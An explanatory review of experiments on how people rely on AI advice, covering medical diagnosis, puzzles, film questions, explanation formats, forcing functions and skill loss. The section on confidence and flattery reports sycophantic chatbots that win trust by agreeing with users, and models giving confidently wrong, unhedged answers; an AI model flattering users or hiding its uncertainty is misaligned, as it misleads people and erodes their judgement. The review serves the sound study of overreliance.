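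Despite its many errors, the assistant improved the doctors' results. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the doctors couldn't use reference works. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

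Assisted doctors did 43.9 points better than unassisted doctors on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse on the easiest. This may be because a suggestion can mislead a doctor who already knows the answer but can't help them much. But the researchers classed cases as hard or easy by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. If those doctors happened to do badly on a case, it would be classed as hard and the assistant would seem more helpful, so chance probably explains part of the pattern.

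In a classroom exercise reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. The weakest students gained most, but unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway, and the exercise had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without AI.

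Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful. But a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed her mind without knowing whether its advice was right. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the chatbot had improved their answers.

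### Good advice that doctors may have ignored

In a trial of 50 physicians that Ethan Goh and other researchers published in 2024, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians would have scored far higher if they had copied answers as good as the model's own, so the trial may be an example of underreliance.

But the researchers didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance. Others may have written poor prompts and never received a correct suggestion to accept or reject. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The model outscored physicians with conventional resources by 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30, and the interval for the benefit of giving physicians GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8.

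Physicians will change their answers when they see a good one. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about it. After answering each of the first two, they read a prewritten GPT-4 answer. For the last two, they could chat with GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man playing the patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

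No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so the advice may not account for the whole gain. The physicians also accepted advice that was mostly good, which does not show that they could recognise good advice. On the first question, only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers tried the case again on a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. Physicians using that version might have become more confident in the same mistake.

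### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Members of the public face similar problems with less expertise to protect them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted a total of 9,593 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and they could catch the mistake by adding up the prices.

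Participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer to the current puzzle or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

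People opened the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Many of them would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, so the second figure overstates how often it misled them.

The results allow a rough estimate of how often it did mislead them. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles with wrong advice, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If it made no difference when they left it closed, then:

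loss when consulted = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

People accepted about 80% of the wrong answers, so roughly a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced right ones, and they would probably have got the rest wrong without help. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when people consulted the chatbot and it was right. The later experiments support the assumption behind this estimate, because people who used the chatbot at most once were about equally accurate whether it was set to give a right or a wrong answer.

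People with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people without it. If they used a different chatbot in the same way, access would raise their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. This is partly because wrong advice can't do much harm to people who would have been wrong anyway.

Confidence rose more than accuracy did. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 65.3 among people without the chatbot and 77.0 among people with access to it. The first group was overconfident by about 20 points and the second by about 26. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on each puzzle, people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

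Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than most researchers do, as strategic delegation by someone who keeps reasoning. When participants in the three experiments consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, participants rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the other 7.1%, participants rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

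These labels describe how people thought, but they are based on what people answered. Someone who copied the chatbot without reading its explanation gave the same answer as someone who checked the explanation and missed the error. People's own reports suggest that both can happen. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they had trusted it more than themselves. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

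In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, which left little time to catch bad advice, regular users of the chatbot solved 71.3% of the puzzles when its answers were right and 12.1% when they were wrong. Participants chose whether to use it regularly, so these figures may partly reflect how regular users differed from other participants.

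The third experiment tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). In signal detection terms, they were much better than the control group at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.2 against 0.3) and only a little more sceptical in general (c of about −0.8 against −1.0).

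The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which one helped. The feedback would also have shown participants that the chatbot was often wrong, which users of a real chatbot may never find out.

Wrong advice still lowered accuracy when people had money and feedback. Every participant in this experiment attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. With money and feedback, people got 64.2% of these puzzles right, but only 45.5% of the puzzles with wrong advice, a difference of about 19 points. In the control group the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a difference of about 12 points. These estimates are too uncertain to show that wrong advice did more harm with money and feedback, but there is no sign that it did less. People with money and feedback caught more of the chatbot's errors, but they would also have got more of those puzzles right on their own.

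### Fewer people who say "I don't know"

The puzzles didn't let people decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes how often people say they don't know. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

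In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the wrong answers appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. The effect therefore didn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

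People with AI also answered fewer questions correctly. When no money was at stake, they got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out, because the number of correct answers would have stayed the same if the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge with false answers.

The near-disappearance of "I don't know" is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and they got no feedback on their answers. If a friend who is usually right about films tells you that the uniform was blue, you will probably answer "blue", and that isn't a failure to recognise your own ignorance. The researchers didn't test whether people would behave differently with a human adviser or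 with an AI that was usually right.

They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the confidence people need before they are willing to respond. Alternatively, that threshold may stay the same while the AI's answer raises people's confidence above it. One experiment measured confidence and, in some groups, paid 10 cents for a correct answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering earns money on average if a person is more than 50% likely to be correct. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering was reasonable given how confident they were. But they were overconfident, since only 17% of their answers were correct.

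How the researchers counted suspended judgement also matters, because they included blank responses and random typing as well as explicit statements of ignorance. Participants were paid 30 pence, and some who left a question blank may not have thought about it at all. When an AI answer is on the screen, copying it takes about as little effort as leaving a blank.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In the paper's third main study, which reminded participants of the payment rule before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time when money was at stake and 2% when it wasn't. They also consulted the AI less often, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payment rule. Based on the reported rates, people without AI would have lost an average of about 3 cents each over the six questions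 and people with AI about 36 cents, so both groups would have done better to leave every question blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their findings with older research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a research announcement from the University of Milano-Bicocca, also reports that people use good advice less than they could. Studies of advice often ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice, which can make them stick to that answer. This may partly explain the difference, because neither the film questions nor the puzzles required a first answer, and many people had no answer of their own to the film questions.

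### When following the AI makes sense

The experimenters decided how often the advice would be wrong. It was wrong on 30% of the 40 test mammograms, on about half the puzzles and on nearly all the film questions. Estimating the harm in ordinary use would require knowing both how often an AI is wrong and how often people follow its wrong advice. These experiments measure only how often people follow wrong advice, which may depend on the error rate.

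It isn't obvious how the frequent errors in laboratory studies affect their results. They may make people suspicious, and the studies would then underestimate how readily people accept a rare mistake. Wrong instructions were rare in Skitka's flight simulator, and the students followed about two-thirds of them. But rare errors do less total damage, even if people accept every one.

A sensible policy can also lead someone to accept an occasional error. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the software is right on 95, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 cases, and the software will be right on 19 of them. If she has no other way to judge which answer is right, she should defer to the software every time, although this means accepting four wrong answers on cases she would have got right. If the software is right on only 70 cases, they will disagree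 on 38 and she will be right on 24 of them, so she should keep her own answer.

The right policy therefore depends on an error rate that the participants didn't know. In the mammography experiment, the researchers gave the radiologists a misleading impression of that rate. A radiologist who started with no opinion about the system and saw that its first ten suggestions were correct might reasonably have put its accuracy at about 92%, but it was 70% on the next 40 mammograms. This makes the radiologists' trust more understandable, though it doesn't fully excuse their errors, because they could also look at the images.

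Shaw and Nave's paper describes surrender as "not inherently irrational", and Nave said on a conference call with The Capitol Forum that it makes sense when the AI is right. But users have to decide whether to accept an answer before they know if it is right. The AI's record of good answers helps them decide only if the next question resembles the earlier ones.

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their six film questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of the 18 replies matched the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another reply explained that the animal on the pirates' ship in *Asterix* changes from book to book. The other four were wrong and contained no hedging. All three models misidentified the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, and each made a different mistake.

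The sample is small and the researchers had picked the questions to defeat another model, so it gives little evidence of how often these models are wrong in general. It does show that nearly all participants in the experiments had a much worse adviser than they could have found elsewhere at the time. It also shows why a good adviser can be hard to use well. Someone who had seen one of these models correctly identify a hairstyle and a pet cat would have had no warning that its next answer, given in the same confident tone, was false.

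Most of the medical experiments also used simulated cases, which could bias the results either way. Doctors may take less care when no patient can be harmed, or more care because they know someone is watching. Goh and colleagues suggest the latter about their own participants, whom a researcher observed by video. Most of these experiments also leave out other chances a clinic has to catch a mistake, such as a colleague's opinion or a further test.

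The balance of good and bad advice in practice also differs from that in these experiments. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, where the AI made errors at its natural rate, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. This is consistent with the eye-tracking study. Readers could be less likely to notice a cancer the AI has missed and still find more cancers in total, because the AI points out others they would have overlooked.

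## Experiments that change how the assistant helps

In most of the experiments with planted errors, the assistant gave an answer, sometimes with a short explanation. Researchers have also given people similar advice in different forms to test changes such as showing the assistant's reasoning, withholding its answer until the user has tried the problem, or indicating uncertainty.

When a change leads people to follow less wrong advice, it may have improved their discrimination (d′) or only shifted their general leaning (c).

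### When checking is cheaper than solving

In most early experiments, people followed wrong AI advice at least as often when it came with an explanation as when it didn't, even though a wrong answer should come with a flawed argument that helps people catch the mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposed that this happens because accepting an answer takes no effort, while checking it or solving the problem does, and people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain.

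Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a user earns 50 cents for each correct answer. If checking always led her to the correct answer, she would earn an average of 10 cents more by checking than by accepting the advice, so checking is worthwhile if she would do that work for less than 10 cents. If a correct answer earned her 1 cent, checking would add a fifth of a cent, and she would probably not bother. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice much less work than solving the task. Earlier experiments often used explanations that took about as long to check as the task took to solve.

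Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants picked the correct exit from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was much harder to follow, and people who saw it overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance. In a final variation, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

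The highlighted path seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Their accuracy in the largest mazes rose, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. If the path had only made people more suspicious, they would have rejected many right suggestions too, and their accuracy in those mazes would probably have fallen.

But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because it is a complete proof of the answer and anyone can compare it with the maze. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may not have.

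### Explanations written by language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

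Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors.

The study's own figures suggest that step-by-step reasoning did not make mistakes much easier to find. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with it, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of those that came with only a few words of explanation, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The groups differed more on right diagnoses, of which radiologists followed 91% to 94% with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. Any gain in telling right diagnoses from wrong ones therefore came from accepting more good advice.

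GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% in the plain format. When the researchers kept only the cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. The group still had an advantage in a regression on all the cases that adjusted for the model's correctness, so the format may help, but probably by less than the main reported figure.

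The list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. These figures may exaggerate the list's influence, because some radiologists would have made the same mistake alone and the model was wrong on different cases in different formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

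Radiologists can compare an explanation with the scan, but members of the public who ask a chatbot a factual question often have nothing to compare it with. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

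| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed.

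Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, but even with sources, they could barely tell the two apart.

The best format depends on the model's accuracy. People did better with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and better with both sources and an explanation when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, adding an explanation to the sources would raise their overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

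Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click, though those who clicked may have been more careful in general. Clicking roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, so the cost-benefit account can explain why so few did it. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and false or irrelevant ones might make a wrong answer more believable.

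Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, it wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, and only three explanations contained them, so those three questions may have been easier.

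When an AI shows its path through a maze, people can check the answer against the maze itself. A chatbot's explanation mostly adds more claims from the chatbot, which a reader who doesn't know the subject can't check without looking elsewhere. She may also form new beliefs about the subject from the explanation, true or false, whether or not she accepts the answer.

### Help at the start, at the end or throughout

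People may use the same assistant differently depending on when they get it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they were city councillors. A company that had contaminated the city's water was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept the offer.

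Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could draw on all seven documents, was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and assessment of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

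| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Documents recalled, 10 min | Documents recalled, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. They also scored higher than people without it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Late access may have been little more than a distraction, since 38% of the people with late access said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively.

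With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot scored higher than those who started with it. Zhi and colleagues write that early access "impaired" performance when time was sufficient, but none of the differences in essay score between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that extra time helped people less if they started with the chatbot. Twenty more minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for those with none, but only 1.2 for those with continuous access and 0.7 for those with early access.

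Zhi and colleagues found a possible reason when they counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. With more time, people who began alone produced about two more of these arguments, while people who began with the chatbot produced almost no more. The early-access group then had 20 minutes without the chatbot, as long as the late-access group had at the start, but they seem to have kept to the arguments they already had.

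Late access had one clear advantage over no access when people had 30 minutes. Both groups made about the same number of arguments, but the late-access group's were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour after consulting the chatbot. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people should think before they ask, provided there is time to do both.

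The study can't show whether the timing of access helps people tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers found no cases in testing where the chatbot misrepresented the documents. The nearest measure is how well participants judged the documents themselves. Among those given 30 minutes, people with continuous access correctly rated the trustworthiness of 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for people without the chatbot. They also remembered about one document fewer, which matters for someone who has to answer questions from memory at the council meeting but may not for someone who will have the documents there.

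Early help may work better for other tasks. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. A doctor needs one correct diagnosis and may benefit from hearing it before committing to a wrong one, but a councillor who settles too early on the chatbot's arguments can miss some of the many she needs.

### Making people think first

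A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people stop and think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In it, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

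Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had a forcing function, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

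Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy, which was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. By subtraction, accuracy on questions where the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. Together with the rates at which people followed wrong suggestions (64% and 48%), these figures imply that d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing therefore seems to have made people slightly better at judging the advice and less inclined to accept it.

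Participants rated the system as more complex when it forced them to think, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their average trust and their wish to use the system often were only slightly lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The paper is often cited for showing that people dislike such features, but the dislike was concentrated among those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort. Forcing made them trust the system less and want to use it less, although they also gained the most from it. People who enjoy mental effort less improved less, and forcing had no significant effect on their ratings.

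Those participants judged one suggestion at a time, but current assistants often propose a plan with several steps and then carry it out. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with planted errors in three of them. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

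Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance the most. People who did it accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who did the what-if exercise. They also accepted fewer than people who did neither, but that difference wasn't significant. The assumptions group also wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts, so there is no sign that the exercise simply made people suspicious of every draft. But participants found the what-if exercise more helpful.

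In a second analysis, however, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who did the assumptions exercise had less than half the odds of a correct judgement that people who did neither had. This analysis also reverses the raw ranking of all four groups and finds the faulty drafts easier to judge than the sound ones, whereas the raw data show the opposite. One would expect these reversals if the statistical model had accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, the adjusted analysis would support the exercise more strongly than the raw figures do. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

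Other results are also mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people assign to language models, notes that some studies found forcing functions made automation bias worse. It also mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts. People who have to answer the same question before every suggestion may soon answer it without thinking.

### Choosing the help case by case

An assistant could interrupt people only when an interruption is likely to help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn from data which kind of help to give and when. Participants chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person. On each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button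 that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that bring the most reward, to choose the best kind of help for each of 64 situations. A situation combined the topic of the question, the person's need for cognition and past performance, and whether the AI was right. The reward was:

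reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

Setting λ to 0 produced a policy that maximised immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 produced one that maximised learning.

In a first experiment with 316 people, those with a high need for cognition scored 75% under the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. The policy also led to better scores than constant recommendations in a second experiment with 964 people. But it used information about when the AI was wrong, which a real system would have to estimate, and it usually gave no help in those cases. A person who gets 59% right alone would reach 75% under such a policy by accepting about 81% of the right recommendations, even if they couldn't recognise any wrong ones. The system improved the results by sorting the advice beforehand, so the higher scores are not evidence that people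 became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on later questions without help after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy. But they did no better than people who had always seen a recommendation and an explanation, and the larger experiment did not replicate the advantage over the accuracy policy.

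In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, people overrelied most when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. Yet the learning policy chose this kind of help most often for people with a low need for cognition, the group that learned more under the policy. This may be because the AI's explanations were true but irrelevant when it was wrong, for example that running is intense exercise when the fictional person wanted flexibility. Participants could pick the wrong programme because of such a fact and still learn something about running. If so, overreliance during practice is a poor guide to how much people learn from it.

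### Confidence and flattery

Assistants can also express doubt, and if they did so at the right moments, people would know when to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Kim and colleagues summarise newer studies in which language models expressed doubt in words or highlighted uncertain passages, and report that some of these methods helped people rely on the models appropriately and others didn't.

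Expressions of doubt can help only if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions and hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. A user who rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest will accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.5, even if she knows nothing about the subject. If the chatbot instead hedges on a fifth of its answers regardless of whether they are right, she will trust it less without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of 0). The current models that misidentified details in films did not hedge their wrong answers, so a user with this rule would have accepted all of them.

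Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them, instead increases trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. People who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its responses as better and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, which may be partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

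Personal conflicts have no established right answer, so these experiments can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad. They confirm that people can come to trust a system simply because it agrees with them. The evidence for dependence is weaker, because someone who says they would use a chatbot again may not return to it every day and may still be able to handle the next quarrel alone.

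Users' ratings may still push developers towards flattery, because developers often train language models on people's judgements of which response is better. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the model that agreed with them, and Kim and colleagues' participants rated answers with explanations higher even when the answers were wrong. *To Trust or to Think* found that when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose among these designs by asking its users which they preferred would tend to pick the ones that made errors hardest to notice.

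## Experiments that take the AI away after a short session

Some researchers have let people work with an AI for a few minutes, then removed it and tested what they could do alone. In the largest of these studies, Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults in the United States.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems without AI. People who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, and anyone could skip a problem. Pay was the same however many problems they solved.

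The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and better controls. In the third, 201 people worked on reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Five questions were for practice and three for the test. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. The table shows results on the three test problems, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

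| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| First fractions | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Second fractions | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

Former AI users solved significantly fewer of the three test problems in every experiment. On average, they solved about half a problem fewer in the first experiment, a fifth of a problem fewer in the second and two-fifths fewer in the third.

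### Why the first gap was probably too large

The first analysis included only people who solved at least three of the 12 practice problems, which those with GPT-5 could do by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group.

This imbalance could account for the whole difference. If the AI group had also lost 26% of its members, 44 more people would have left. If those 44 had scored zero, the rest of the AI group would have averaged 75%, one point above the control group. If they had scored 20%, the rest would have averaged about 69%, and the gap would have shrunk from 17 points to between 5 and 6.

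Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment with a pretest. Everyone did three one-step problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none. Together with the attention check, this removed 41 people from each group, or about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The remaining gap was 6 points, or 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), which is a better estimate than the original 17 points. The gap was similar among people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%).

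The evidence on skipping is weaker. Former AI users skipped significantly more problems in the first fractions experiment and in the reading experiment, but the difference in the second fractions experiment was not statistically significant. The uneven exclusions probably exaggerated the result of the first fractions experiment here too, since people who can't do fractions are likely to skip them.

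The reading experiment also used a pretest, but its control group had a different advantage. Instead of a chatbot, this group had a sidebar with tips on answering the questions, such as looking for the one detail that makes an option wrong. The AI group never saw these tips, which were fairly generic but may have contributed to the 13-point gap.

### Lost ability, missed practice, motivation or surprise

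AI users could do worse on such a test because they have lost some ability, or because they have missed practice that improved the other group. They could also be just as able but less willing to try, or suddenly losing the chatbot could disrupt their work for a few minutes.

Lost ability is the least likely explanation for the AI users' lower scores. Adults don't forget how to divide fractions in ten minutes, and the scores aren't evidence that they did. In the second fractions experiment, the pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems took more steps. The control group did about as well on the test as on the pretest, presumably because they had worked through 11 problems in between. AI users who had copied their answers took the harder test without that practice, so they would be expected to score lower even if they had lost no ability.

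Practice may also have helped with one answer, because the test problem (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 had already appeared among the practice problems. Someone who had struggled with it then might have remembered the method or even the result (11/20), and people who got it wrong in practice also saw the solution. An AI user who pasted in the right answer may never have looked at how to get it.

Liu and colleagues use skipping to measure persistence, meaning the willingness to keep working on a problem without help. They argue that this measure is independent of ability because wrong answers weren't penalized, so skipping was a choice not to try. But people are more likely to skip a problem if they don't know how to start, so missed practice alone could lead to more skipping. Giving up also can't explain the whole gap in solved problems, because in each experiment about half of it came from extra wrong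 answers and the other half from extra skips.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI might reduce persistence, though the experiments tested neither. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may not discover that they can solve it.

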